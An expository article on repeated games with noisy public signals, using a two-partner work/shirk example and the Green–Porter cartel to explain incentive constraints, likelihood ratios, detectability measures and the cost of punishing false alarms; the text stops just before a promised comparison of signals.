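# How the sensitivity of public signals to players' actions limits payoffs in repeated games

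## Repeated games with noisy public signals

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision again and again, and each can base their choice on what happened before. Economists use these games to model lasting relationships, such as those between firms that keep prices high together, business partners, or a company and its supplier. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even for players who care only about themselves, because a partner who is cheated today can respond tomorrow.

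In a repeated game, players can respond to past play only through what they observe. In the simplest models, every player sees exactly what the others did, which game theorists call perfect monitoring. Under imperfect public monitoring, players do not see each other's actions but all see the same public signal, a noisy outcome whose probabilities depend on those actions.

The best-known example in this line of work is the cartel in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984). Firms that sell an identical product agree to restrict output to keep the price up. No firm sees how much the others produce, but all of them see the market price, which depends on total output and on a random shock to demand that nobody observes directly. A drop in price can therefore result from either secret overproduction or lower demand. To deal with this, the firms agree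 on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the restricted output. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if, for every firm, the extra profit from producing slightly more just balances the added risk of a price war.

### The model and a partnership

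Players repeat a stage game. In each period, each player i picks an action from a finite list, and all players pick at the same time. An action profile a describes how each player chooses. It is pure if the players choose definite actions and mixed if they choose at random with given probabilities. Player i's expected payoff in that period is u_i(a). Everyone then sees a signal y, which occurs with probability p(y | a). The signal distribution at a consists of the probabilities of all possible signals.

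Suppose two partners each either work or shirk. At the end of the period, they see the outcome of their joint project, which is either a good or a bad signal.

| Actions | Partner 1's payoff | Partner 2's payoff | Probability of a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Only partner 1 shirks | 3 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Only partner 2 shirks | −1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Both shirk | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

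The payoffs come from the partnership game in Wolitzky's MIT lectures, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024). If the partners met only once, both would shirk, because shirking gives a player 1 more whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 if the other works, 0 instead of −1 if the other shirks). Each would get 0, although both would get 2 if they worked. The extra 1 from shirking is the deviation gain, g, which is what a player gains in the current period by departing from the prescribed action.

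The usual approach is to treat the table's payoffs as averages and let what a partner actually receives depend only on their own action and the public signal. A partner then learns nothing from their earnings that they don't already know from the signal and their own action. Here a partner who works would receive 3 after a good signal and −7 after a bad one, and a partner who shirks would receive 9 or −6. These figures average out to the payoffs in the table.

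Players prefer payoffs now to payoffs later. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of next period's payoff relative to today's, so a δ close to 1 means a patient player. To keep payoffs from the whole game on the same scale as payoffs from one period, theorists work with the average discounted payoff:

(1 − δ) × [u_i(a₁) + δ u_i(a₂) + δ² u_i(a₃) + …]

where a₁, a₂, a₃ are the profiles in successive periods. A partner who gets 2 in every period has an average payoff of exactly 2. The factor 1 − δ also means that any single period counts for little when players are patient. With δ = 0.95, one extra unit today adds 0.05 to the average.

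### What keeps a partner working

The continuation payoff, w_i(y), is the average discounted payoff that player i expects from the next period on, once signal y has appeared. A player's payoff from the whole game then splits into today and everything after:

v_i = (1 − δ) u_i(a) + δ Σ p(y | a) w_i(y)

with the sum running over all signals y.

Suppose player i considers switching from the prescribed action to another, so that the profile changes from a to a′. Today's payoff rises by g. The promised continuation payoffs w_i(y) stay exactly as they were, because the others cannot see the switch and can react only to the signal. All that changes in the future is how likely each signal is. The switch therefore does not pay if

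(1 − δ) g ≤ δ Σ [p(y | a) − p(y | a′)] w_i(y).

The left side of this incentive constraint is today's gain from deviating, and the right side is the discounted expected loss of continuation payoff. That loss depends on the differences in brackets, because a deviation lowers a player's later payoff only to the extent that it shifts probability from signals with high continuation payoffs to signals with low ones.

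In the partnership, shirking raises the chance of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.4. With δ = 0.95, the constraint becomes 0.05 ≤ 0.95 × 0.3 × [w(good) − w(bad)], so the continuation payoff must be at least 0.175 higher after a good signal than after a bad one. This difference is about three and a half times the gain from shirking, which is one unit in one period and so worth 0.05. It has to be that large because shirking raises the chance of losing it by only 30 percentage points and the loss comes a period later. If shirking raised the chance of a bad signal by less, the difference would have to be larger still.

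If a player's action does not affect the signal, no stake, however large, can get that player to do anything they would not do in a single period. Suppose that in a different partnership the bad signal has probability 0.1 whenever partner 1 works, whatever partner 2 does. Every bracket in the constraint for partner 2's shirking is then zero, so the right side is zero and the constraint fails for any positive gain from shirking. Harsher punishments and more patience do not help, because they only multiply zero.

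An informative signal also fails to give players an incentive to work if nobody acts on it. *Repeated Games II*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Levin, 2006), uses this to show why noisy monitoring usually rules out full efficiency. For both partners to average exactly 2, both must work in every period, after every signal that can occur. The continuation payoff is then 2 after both good and bad signals, so shirking doesn't reduce a partner's future payoff. This violates the incentive constraint, which requires a higher continuation payoff after a good signal than after a bad one. So no equilibrium gives the partners exactly (2, 2), however patient they are. How close they can come depends on the signal.

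### Equilibria that depend only on the signals

The incentive constraint takes the promised continuation payoffs as given. Because no outside authority enforces these promises, the payoffs must result from the players' own later behaviour, which must also satisfy incentive constraints.

The public history is the list of past signals. A public strategy makes a player's action depend only on the public history, not on the player's own past actions, which the others never saw. In a perfect public equilibrium, every player uses a public strategy, and after every public history each player's strategy from then on is optimal given the others'. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007) point out in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* that when all strategies are public, no player needs to form beliefs about what the others privately remember.

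The restriction is milder than it looks, because if my partner's behaviour depends only on past signals, my own past actions tell me nothing about what my partner will do next, and I lose nothing by ignoring them too. Wolitzky also notes that every pure-strategy equilibrium has the same outcomes as some perfect public equilibrium in pure strategies. But when players randomize, my own past action, together with the signal, may help me guess what my partner did, and both of us may want to use that knowledge. Strategies that depend on a player's own past actions as well as on the signals are called private strategies. *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi, 2001) constructs examples in which they lead to equilibria quite unlike the public ones.

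Perfect public equilibrium is convenient because it is recursive. After any signal, the players face the same infinite game they faced at the start, and their strategies from then on are again a perfect public equilibrium. So a set of payoffs, one for each player, is an equilibrium outcome exactly when some current action profile and continuation payoffs w(y) produce it through the equation for v_i above, the incentive constraint holds for every player and every possible deviation, and each w(y) is itself an equilibrium payoff. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) builds its theory on this observation. The continuation payoffs work like wages tied to a noisy measure of output, except that they can come only from the value of the players' own future cooperation.

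The third requirement looks circular, but self-generation gets around this. A bounded set of payoffs W is self-generating if each payoff in W can be sustained by some current action profile plus continuation payoffs that also lie in W. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff. Starting from any payoff in W, players play the profile that sustains it and observe the signal. The continuation payoff promised after that signal is also in W, so it has its own profile and continuation payoffs, and so on in every later period. This procedure gives each player a complete strategy. No player ever gains from a single deviation, which is enough to rule out gains from longer ones. W must be bounded because players could otherwise "sustain" a payoff by promising a slightly larger one each period and never delivering it.

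Levin analyses a strategy for a noisy partnership of this kind that shows the method at work. Both partners work in the first period. After that they work if the last signal was good and shirk if it was bad. With the numbers in the table and δ = 0.95, each partner's average payoff is about 1.638 at the start of a period in which they are due to work and about 1.448 at the start of one in which they are due to shirk. Both figures satisfy the equation for v_i:

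- working: 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.9 × 1.638 + 0.1 × 1.448) ≈ 1.638
- shirking: 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × (0.4 × 1.638 + 0.6 × 1.448) ≈ 1.448

The gap between the two payoffs is 0.190, more than the 0.175 needed to keep a partner working. In a shirking period, a partner could work alone to make a good signal more likely, but would lose 0.05 and gain only 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.190, or about 0.036, so the partner is better off shirking. The set containing just these two payoffs is therefore self-generating, and the strategy is a perfect public equilibrium. The partners must be fairly patient, because if δ is below about 0.91, the gap is too small and they shirk.

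Pearce and colleagues also showed how to use the recursion to compute the full set of equilibrium payoffs. The method starts with every feasible payoff of the stage game and keeps only those that some current action profile can sustain with continuation payoffs from that set. It then repeats this step on the payoffs that remain, and the sets shrink towards the equilibrium set.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

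Even when nobody deviates from the strategy above, a bad signal follows one working period in ten and falsely triggers a punishment. The partners then shirk until the next good signal, which takes two and a half periods on average, so over the long run they spend a fifth of their time shirking.

Each partner knows the other's strategy and knows that following it was optimal, so neither concludes from a bad signal that the other shirked. The punishment is still necessary. If the partners could be relied on to forgive and carry on working, the continuation payoff would be the same after both signals, the incentive constraint would fail, and working would never have been optimal. Each partner is also willing to carry out the punishment, because shirking is optimal when they expect the other to shirk.

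Green and Porter likewise say of their cartel that "no firm ever defects", and the price gives information only about demand. The firms start price wars anyway, for the same reason the partners shirk. In earlier models with no uncertainty, the threat of a price war deters cheating, so no price war ever occurs. With noise, price wars do occur, which changes how one should read market data. In Green and Porter's model, sudden collapses in prices help hold a stable cartel together. Economists had tended to interpret a collapse followed by a recovery as a sign that a cartel had broken down and re-formed, and some had argued that regulators could leave such industries alone.

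Their main candidate for a real example is the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. They illustrate the model with an industry that sees prices weekly, has a 2.5% chance of a price war starting in any normal week, and fights for ten weeks each time, which makes about one price war a year. These figures are close to Porter's earlier estimates for the railways. They claim only "presumptive evidence" and concede that their assumptions suit few industries. One assumption that matters well beyond cartels is that firms choose only how much to produce, and a single price responds to the total. The firms therefore cannot punish one suspect alone, because a price war hurts all of them. The partnership has the same feature, since a bad signal has probability 0.4 whichever partner shirks.

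The firms can adjust the trigger price and the length of the price wars, but Levin notes that each adjustment has a drawback. A lower trigger price causes fewer false alarms but makes overproducing more tempting, while longer wars reduce that temptation but waste more profit. How well the firms can balance these effects depends on how much more likely a low price becomes when one of them cheats.

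## Measuring how strongly a signal points to a deviation

When one player's deviation changes a pure action profile from a to a′, the signal distribution changes from p(y | a) to p(y | a′). Economists measure the gap between the two distributions in several ways, and a signal can score well on one measure but poorly on another.

### Differences and ratios

The simplest measure is the difference in probability, p(y | a′) − p(y | a), which is how much more often signal y appears because of the deviation. When a partner shirks, the probability of a bad signal rises by 0.3. These differences enter the incentive constraint, so they determine how large a punishment must be (0.175 in the partnership with δ = 0.95).

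With many signals there are many differences, and total variation distance combines them:

TV = ½ Σ |p(y | a) − p(y | a′)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the signal distributions with and without a deviation is the largest change in probability that the deviation causes for any group of signals. If the players punish after some group of signals, and the punishment lowers the deviator's payoff by M, then deviating raises that player's expected loss from punishment by at most M × TV, whichever group they choose. With only two signals, TV is the absolute change in the probability of either one.

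According to *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014), Green (1980) and Sabourian (1990) used total variation as their measure. Both studied games with many players and one aggregate signal, such as a market price, that no single player can move much. The same measure is used in differential privacy, a standard for publishing data that limits how much any one person's record can change the result.

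The likelihood ratio divides the two probabilities instead of subtracting them:

l(y) = p(y | a′) / p(y | a)

In the partnership, the likelihood ratio of shirking to working is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 for a bad signal and 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67 for a good one. An outsider who initially thought working and shirking were equally likely would put the odds of shirking at 4 to 1 after a bad signal.

Now suppose the partners sell in a less predictable market, where a bad signal has probability 0.35 if both work and 0.65 if one shirks. The difference is still 0.3, so the punishment must still lower a partner's continuation payoff by 0.175. The likelihood ratio of a bad signal is only about 1.86, however, and partners who always work are now punished after 35% of periods instead of 10%. Both signals deter shirking equally well, but false alarms reduce the continuation payoff by an average of 0.061 per period with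 the 0.35/0.65 signal and 0.018 with the 0.1/0.4 signal.

### The likelihood ratio difference

Subtracting the likelihood ratio from 1 gives the likelihood ratio difference:

1 − l(y) = [p(y | a) − p(y | a′)] / p(y | a)

In the original partnership this is −3 for a bad signal and 1/3 for a good one. A negative value means the signal is evidence of a deviation. Wolitzky reverses the sign, so a bad signal gets 3, and calls the result "signal informativeness".

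The measure comes from the theory of moral hazard, which deals with contracts between an employer (the principal) and a worker (the agent) whose effort the employer cannot see. James Mirrlees suggested in the 1970s that economists treat the worker as choosing a probability distribution over outcomes. Bengt Holmström, who built on this approach, gives the simplest version in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016). A worker chooses high or low effort, and the employer sees only output x, which has density f_H(x) after high effort and f_L(x) after low effort. The worker dislikes risk and the employer does not mind it. The cheapest pay schedule s(x) that makes the worker choose high effort satisfies

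1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ [1 − f_L(x) / f_H(x)]

where u′ is the worker's value of a little extra pay and λ and μ are positive constants. The expression in brackets is the likelihood ratio difference. Because a worker who dislikes risk values extra pay less when already well paid, the left side rises with pay. The worker therefore earns a bonus after outputs that are more likely with high effort, and takes a cut after outputs that are more likely with low effort. If μ were zero, pay would not depend on output at all.

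When effort varies continuously, the bracket becomes f_a / f, the proportional change in the probability of an output when effort rises slightly. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, interprets it as a benefit-cost ratio. Changing the worker's pay after output x strengthens incentives in proportion to |f_a|, the effect of effort on the chance of x, but adds risk in proportion to f, the chance of x. Similarly, in the partnership, each unit of punishment after a bad signal makes shirking less attractive by 0.3 and lowers the expected payoff of partners who work by 0.1. With the 0.35/0.65 signal, the same deterrence lowers their expected payoff by 0.35.

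Holmström also interprets the ratio as how strongly output indicates effort. He notes, however, that the employer has nothing to infer, because the employer designed the contract to make the worker choose high effort. The partners likewise have nothing to infer when they punish a bad signal they know is a false alarm.

Holmström's best-known result, the informativeness principle, is that an additional signal improves the contract exactly when it carries information about effort that the existing signal lacks. Suppose the partners could tell two kinds of bad outcome apart, a setback and a collapse:

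| Outcome | Probability if both work | Probability if one shirks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 0.02 | 0.16 | 8 |
| Setback | 0.08 | 0.24 | 3 |
| Success | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The two kinds of bad outcome together still have probability 0.1 or 0.4, and total variation is still 0.3. But a collapse is much stronger evidence than a setback, so it helps to know which one happened. If both had a likelihood ratio of 4, telling them apart would not help. Holmström gives the example of insurance against break-ins. If an owner's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not the size of the loss, the best policy has a fixed deductible and covers all losses above it, because the size of the loss carries no information about the precautions.

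The informativeness principle compares a signal only with the same signal plus extra information. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, reviews attempts to compare signals more broadly, including Kim (1995), who ranked them by how widely their likelihood ratios spread. If nobody deviates, the likelihood ratio averages 1 for every signal, so signals differ only in how it varies around 1. Splitting bad outcomes into collapses and setbacks replaces a ratio of 4 with ratios of 8 and 3, whose probability-weighted average is 4. This widens the spread, so the more detailed signal ranks higher.

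Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked this way. For example, a bad outcome is stronger evidence of shirking under the 0.1/0.4 signal than under the 0.35/0.65 signal, but a good outcome is stronger evidence of working under the 0.35/0.65 signal (a ratio of 0.54 against 0.67). Choosing between them requires knowing which kind of loss the players want to limit.

### Detectability

Because the likelihood ratio difference averages zero when nobody deviates, its variance is a natural measure of how much the signal reveals overall:

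χ² = Σ p(y | a) [1 − l(y)]²

Statisticians call this the chi-squared divergence. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) use it in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* to measure how detectable a deviation is. It is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1.0 for the original partnership, about 0.40 for the 0.35/0.65 signal, and 1.4 for the signal that separates collapses from setbacks.

With two signals, the formula reduces to the squared change in either signal's probability caused by the deviation, divided by the product of the two signals' probabilities when nobody deviates. For a given change, detectability is therefore lowest when good and bad signals are equally common, and rises as one becomes rare.

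Detectability also depends on which action the agreement requires. If partner 1 were supposed to shirk while partner 2 works, and deviated by working, the same two distributions would give a detectability of 0.375 instead of 1.0. Bad signals are common under that agreement, so the signal is less informative about a deviation.

If players choose from a continuous range of actions, the matching measure is Fisher information:

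I = Σ p(y | a) [(∂p(y | a) / ∂a_i) / p(y | a)]²

where a_i is player i's action. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe it as a local version of the chi-squared divergence. It measures how fast detectability grows as a player moves away from the prescribed action. Suppose a partner can choose any effort e between 0 and 1, and the probability of a bad signal is 0.4 − 0.3e. At full effort, Fisher information is 0.1 × 3² + 0.9 × (1/3)² = 1.0. A partner who holds back a fraction h of full effort produces a detectability of h², so slacking off by a tenth gives only 0.01.

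Small deviations are thus very hard to detect, but they also bring small gains. If holding back a fraction h of effort earns h times the gain from shirking completely, then at h = 0.1 both the gain and the square root of detectability are one-tenth of their values under complete shirking. This leaves the incentive problem unchanged, as the next calculation shows.

### From detectability to incentives

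A deviator loses Σ [p(y | a) − p(y | a′)] w(y) in expected continuation payoff. Write w̄ for the average continuation payoff when nobody deviates. The differences in brackets add up to zero, so subtracting w̄ from every w(y) changes nothing. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(y | a) then gives

loss = Σ p(y | a) × [1 − l(y)] × [w(y) − w̄]

This is the covariance between the likelihood ratio difference and the continuation payoff. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

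loss ≤ √(χ² × Var(w))

where Var(w) is the variance of the continuation payoff when nobody deviates. If either variance is zero, a deviator loses nothing.

To deter a deviation with gain g, the loss must be at least (1 − δ)g / δ. Rearranging gives the smallest variance that can do it:

Var(w) ≥ (1 / χ²) × [(1 − δ)g / δ]²

In the partnership with δ = 0.95, the standard deviation of a partner's continuation payoff must be at least 0.053 with the 0.1/0.4 signal and 0.084 with the 0.35/0.65 signal. Withholding a tenth of full effort instead of all of it gives a partner a tenth of the gain and has a tenth of the square root of detectability, so the minimum with the 0.1/0.4 signal is still 0.053.

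Statisticians call the same inequality the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound and use it to bound how precise an estimate can be. As stated in lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, the variance of an estimate is at least the squared change in its average between two distributions, divided by their chi-squared divergence. Replacing "estimate" with "continuation payoff" gives the condition for deterring a deviation.

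The players reach the minimum when the continuation payoff moves in exact proportion to the likelihood ratio difference:

w(y) − w̄ = (1 / χ²) × [(1 − δ)g / δ] × [1 − l(y)]

With two signals, any continuation payoffs fit this pattern, but with three there is a choice of schedule. If the partners can tell collapses from setbacks, the schedule with the least variance lowers the continuation payoff by 0.263 after a collapse and 0.075 after a setback, and raises it by 0.013 after a success, all relative to the average. The standard deviation of the continuation payoff is then 0.044, compared with 0.053 if the partners punished both bad outcomes equally.

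Like Holmström's pay schedule, this one deviates furthest from the average after the signals that reveal most. The reason for minimising variance is different, because a worker who dislikes risk must be paid to bear it, while the repeated game does not assume that players dislike risk. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that variance matters when players provide incentives through small movements along the smooth edge of the set of payoffs they can reach, because those movements waste more as their variance grows. If a punishment lowers everyone's payoff instead, the average loss is smallest when players punish only after the signal with the highest likelihood ratio, which here is a collapse.

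### When rare signals drive the measures apart

If no signal is very rare, it matters little which measure one uses. Suppose every signal has probability at least ε when nobody deviates. Then, as Sugaya and Wolitzky point out, detectability lies between two multiples of squared total variation:

4 TV² ≤ χ² ≤ 4 TV² / ε

For the original partnership, with ε = 0.1, the limits are 0.36 and 3.6, and the actual value is 1.0. Detectability is also tied to the likelihood ratio. It is an average of [1 − l(y)]², so it lies between ε times the largest of these squares and the largest itself. When monitoring becomes noisier while ε stays fixed, all the measures approach their no-information values together.

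When some signals are rare, the chi-squared divergence between two distributions can be arbitrarily large even if they are arbitrarily close in total variation. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Bounds Among f-Divergences*, note that this is true of relative entropy, another standard measure of distance, and the chi-squared divergence is always at least as large as relative entropy.

Suppose the only evidence of shirking in the partnership is an angry letter from a client, which arrives with probability 0.0001 if both partners work and 0.01 if one shirks. The measures now disagree sharply:

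| Signal | Total variation | Highest likelihood ratio | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome, 0.1 or 0.4 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Bad outcome, 0.35 or 0.65 | 0.3 | 1.86 | 0.40 |
| Collapse, setback or success | 0.3 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Angry letter, 0.0001 or 0.01 | 0.0099 | 100 | 0.98 |

The letter is about as good as the original signal by detectability and far better by likelihood ratio, because it almost never gives a false alarm. But a partner who shirks goes undetected 99 times in 100, so with δ = 0.95 the letter would have to lower that partner's continuation payoff by 5.3. Full cooperation is worth only 2 to each partner, so no such punishment exists. Total variation, the measure on which the letter does worst, is the one that reflects this problem. More patient partners could use the letter, because with δ = 0.99 the required loss is only about 1.02.

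Contracts do not always have this limit. Holmström's lecture describes an example from Mirrlees in which output equals effort plus normally distributed noise. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and effort is either 1 or 0. An output below −2 is about 17 times as likely with low effort as with high effort, and an output below −4 about 110 times. The employer can pay a fixed wage if output is above a very low cutoff and impose a huge penalty if it is below. If there is no limit to how badly off the penalty can leave the worker, the employer can keep lowering the cutoff and raising the penalty, so that a worker who makes the effort almost never pays it. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, written in 1975) gives conditions under which contracts come arbitrarily close to what the employer could achieve by observing effort directly. Holmström calls the example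 "extremely unrealistic". The scheme fails in a repeated game because players can threaten one another only with the loss of future payoffs, which are bounded.

If a signal occurs only after a deviation, its likelihood ratio is infinite and the formula for detectability divides by zero. Sugaya and Wolitzky rule this out by assuming that any signal that can occur after one action profile can also occur after every other. Without that assumption, players could punish such a signal as harshly as they liked and never punish anyone by mistake.

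### Deviations that cancel out

When the partners can deviate in more than one way, a signal that can detect each deviation separately may still not be enough to deter them all. Suppose a partner can shirk, or can neglect the project and dress up the results. Dressing up the results lowers the probability of a bad signal to 0.05 and earns the partner 0.2 more than honest work. Rewarding good signals to deter shirking makes this second deviation even more attractive, because it produces good signals more often than honest work does.

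A partner who shirks one time in seven and dresses up the results the rest of the time produces a bad signal with probability 1/7 × 0.4 + 6/7 × 0.05 = 0.1, the same as under honest work. This mixture earns about 0.31 more per period than honest work, and the signals can't distinguish the two, so no continuation payoffs can make honest work worthwhile, however patient the partners are.

A player's deviations are detectable only if no mixture of them reproduces the signal distribution of the prescribed action. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this condition holds exactly when, under some schedule of continuation payoffs, every deviation leaves the player worse off. With two signals, each action corresponds to one number, the probability of a bad signal, and mixtures of the two deviations cover every number from 0.05 to 0.4. Honest work, at 0.1, lies inside that range, so any schedule that punishes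 a move in one direction rewards a move in the other. If honest work lay outside the range, every deviation would shift the probability the same way, and one punishment would deter them all. With more signals, the same argument holds for points and regions in place of numbers and ranges.

The detectability of the least detectable mixture that excludes the prescribed action measures how far the condition is from failing. It is 1.0 when shirking is the only deviation and zero when partners can also make the results look better than they are.

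A better signal can solve the problem. Suppose clients complain about 5% of the time after honest work or shirking, but 45% of the time after a dressed-up result, and the partners can distinguish good outcomes with complaints from those without. No mixture of the two deviations can then produce the same signals as honest work, because dressing up results raises the complaint rate. With δ = 0.95, a punishment of 0.175 after a bad outcome and about 0.048 after a complaint deters both deviations.

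The condition ensures that players can deter deviations however large the gains. When a mixture of deviations imitates the prescribed action, players can still sustain that action if the mixture is not profitable. For example, if dressing up the results earned 0.5 less than honest work, the untraceable mixture would lose about 0.29 per period on average. Any difference in continuation payoff between 0.175 and 0.526 would then keep a partner working honestly, even though no one could detect from the signal that they were mixing the two deviations in the right proportions.

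## What it costs to punish everyone after a bad signal

In the partnership, a bad signal is equally likely whichever partner shirks, so it gives no reason to punish one more than the other. The simplest response is to treat both alike. A perfect public equilibrium is strongly symmetric if all players behave identically after every history. In such an equilibrium, the partners can punish only by both shirking, which lowers both their payoffs. This is value destruction, because the payoff one partner loses does not go to the other.

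False alarms mean that partners who always work still destroy some value. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, derived how much. If π is each player's payoff when everyone cooperates, and mutual shirking pays 0, the best strongly symmetric payoff is

v = π − g / (l − 1)

where g is the deviation gain and l is the likelihood ratio of the bad signal. In the partnership π = 2, g = 1 and l = 4, so v = 5/3, or about 1.67.

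### Deriving the formula

Let p be the probability of a bad signal when both partners work and q the probability when one shirks, so that l = q/p. Let v be the highest payoff that any strongly symmetric equilibrium gives the partners. Both work today. After a good signal they continue with v, and after a bad signal their continuation payoff is lower by D. The value equation is

v = (1 − δ)π + δ(v − pD)

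Collecting the v terms and dividing by 1 − δ gives

v = π − δpD / (1 − δ)

The partners therefore want the smallest D that still deters shirking. A partner who shirks gains g today and raises the chance of losing D by q − p. At the smallest sufficient D, the two sides of the incentive constraint are equal:

(1 − δ)g = δ(q − p)D

Solving this for D and substituting it into the previous equation makes every δ cancel:

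v = π − pg / (q − p) = π − g / (l − 1)

The partners can't do better by treating good signals differently. They can't continue with more than v, the best payoff available, and continuing with less would lower their payoff and make shirking more tempting. They also can't do better by shirking first, because they would then get 0 today and at most v from tomorrow. That would make v no larger than δv, which is impossible if v is positive. The formula assumes that the partners don't randomize their actions, because randomizing can change the likelihood ratio.

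A strategy that Wolitzky calls tolerant grim trigger reaches this payoff. The partners work until they see a bad signal, then consult a random event that both can see, such as a die roll. With some probability they shirk forever, and otherwise they keep working until the next bad signal. Each partner loses all of v if they shirk forever, so the right probability is D/v. At δ = 0.9, D is 0.37 and a bad signal leads to permanent shirking with probability about 0.22.

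Wolitzky improves on ordinary grim trigger, in which the first bad signal ends cooperation permanently. Levin's strategy from earlier, in which the partners shirk until the next good signal, punishes less than grim trigger but still slightly too much, so at δ = 0.95 its payoff is 1.638 instead of 1.667.

### Why patience does not reduce the cost

Shirking brings one extra unit today and raises the chance of punishment by 0.3, so deterring it takes a punishment equivalent to losing 1/0.3, or about 3.33, units today. This holds at every δ, which is why δ drops out. Partners who work are still punished after one period in ten, so they lose 0.33 per period on average. The term g/(l − 1) is this expected loss from false alarms.

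More patient partners can punish less often, but each punishment then costs them more:

| δ | Chance that a bad signal ends cooperation | Cost of permanent shirking, in today's units | Average number of working periods before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 15 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 32 | 95 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 165 | 495 |

The product of the second and third columns is 3.33 in every row. Cooperation lasts eleven times as long at δ = 0.99 as at δ = 0.9, but the partners also care about a future roughly ten times as long. Weighted by discounting, they work five-sixths of the time in each case.

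If the partners do not adjust the probability, their payoffs fall as they become more patient. Under ordinary grim trigger, cooperation lasts ten periods on average regardless of the discount factor. Each partner's payoff is about 1.05 at δ = 0.9 and 0.18 at δ = 0.99, and it approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

Partners without a die can punish every bad signal for a fixed number of periods, as Green and Porter's firms do. Very patient partners need just over two periods of shirking to deter each other from deviating. They see a bad signal once in every ten working periods, so they would shirk for about two periods in twelve and again lose a sixth of the payoff from working. But they can only punish for whole periods, so they have to shirk for three, and their payoff falls to about 1.54.

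Patience does determine whether the partners can cooperate at all. They have nothing worse to threaten than permanent shirking, so D cannot exceed v. With the 0.1/0.4 signal this requires

(1 − δ) / (0.3δ) ≤ 5/3

which holds when δ is at least 2/3. Below that value the best symmetric payoff is 0, and at 2/3 it jumps to 5/3, where it stays however patient the partners become.

### Signals too weak to support any cooperation

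With the 0.35/0.65 signal, the partners need the same punishment of 3.33 units but impose it after 35% of working periods, which lowers their payoff by 1.17 on average. Their best payoff falls from 1.67 to 0.83, and they can reach it only if δ is at least 0.8.

Suppose the market worsens further, so that a bad signal has probability 0.6 if both work and 0.9 if one shirks. The difference is still 0.3, but the average loss from punishment is now 0.6 × 3.33 = 2, which equals the partners' entire gain from working. However patient they are, they shirk in every strongly symmetric equilibrium.

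In general, v is positive only if

l > 1 + g/π

In the partnership, the cutoff is 1.5, which is exactly the last signal's ratio. The cutoff is higher when shirking is more tempting and lower when cooperation is worth more. If the payoff from mutual shirking isn't 0, π in this condition becomes the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual shirking.

A signal can fail this test even if it sometimes proves that both partners worked. Suppose one project in ten is a triumph when both work, and triumphs never happen when one of them shirks. A triumph then proves that nobody shirked, but the partners cannot reward each other with more than v, so they can use the signal only by punishing ordinary results. An ordinary result has probability 0.9 if both work and 1 if one shirks, a ratio of only 1.11. Punishing ordinary results would reduce payoffs by an average of nine units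 per period, when the payoff from cooperation is only two. No outcome that occurs at least two-thirds of the time when both work can support cooperation here, because its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1.5.

### Choosing which signals to punish

When there are more than two signals, the partners must decide which of them to punish and how severely. Let D(y) be the drop in continuation payoff after signal y. The incentive constraint becomes

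(1 − δ)g ≤ δ Σ p(y | a) × [l(y) − 1] × D(y)

Write l* for the highest likelihood ratio of any signal. Replacing every l(y) by l* can only make the right side larger, so

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(l* − 1) × Σ p(y | a) D(y)

The remaining sum is the average drop in continuation payoff when nobody shirks. It must therefore be at least (1 − δ)g / [δ(l* − 1)], and the value equation turns this into

v ≤ π − g / (l* − 1)

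To reach this limit, the partners must punish only the signal with the highest ratio. If they could tell collapses from setbacks, for example, they would forgive setbacks and punish only collapses, which have a ratio of 8. Their payoff would then be 2 − 1/7, or about 1.86, compared with 1.67 if they punished both alike.

Only patient partners can rely on punishing collapses alone. Shirking raises the chance of a collapse by only 0.14, so the punishment for a collapse has to be more than twice as large as before. Even shirking forever is not a large enough punishment unless δ is at least 0.794. Below that, the partners must also punish some setbacks. At δ = 0.75, the best they can do is shirk forever after every collapse and about 31% of setbacks, for a payoff of 1.76. At δ = 2/3, they have to punish every bad outcome, and their payoff falls back to 1.67.

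The partners are in effect choosing a statistical test. Let P be the probability that their rule punishes them when both work and Q the probability that it does so when one shirks. The ratio Q/P then takes the place of l in the formula for v, while the difference Q − P determines how patient they must be. They want the highest ratio whose difference is large enough. Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, state the problem in this form for a game in which one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once. The same formula applies there because nobody can collect, as a future reward, what the long-lived player loses. In the notation of the partnership, their condition for cooperation is

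(1 − δ)/δ ≤ (π/g)(Q − P) − P

Punishing signal y as well as the others adds p(y | a) × [(π/g)(l(y) − 1) − 1] to the right side. This is positive exactly when l(y) is above 1 + g/π, so the same cutoff determines whether cooperation is possible and which signals are worth punishing. The least patient partners who can cooperate punish every signal above the cutoff, while more patient partners punish only the stronger of these signals.

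The condition makes it possible to compare signals on both payoff and required patience:

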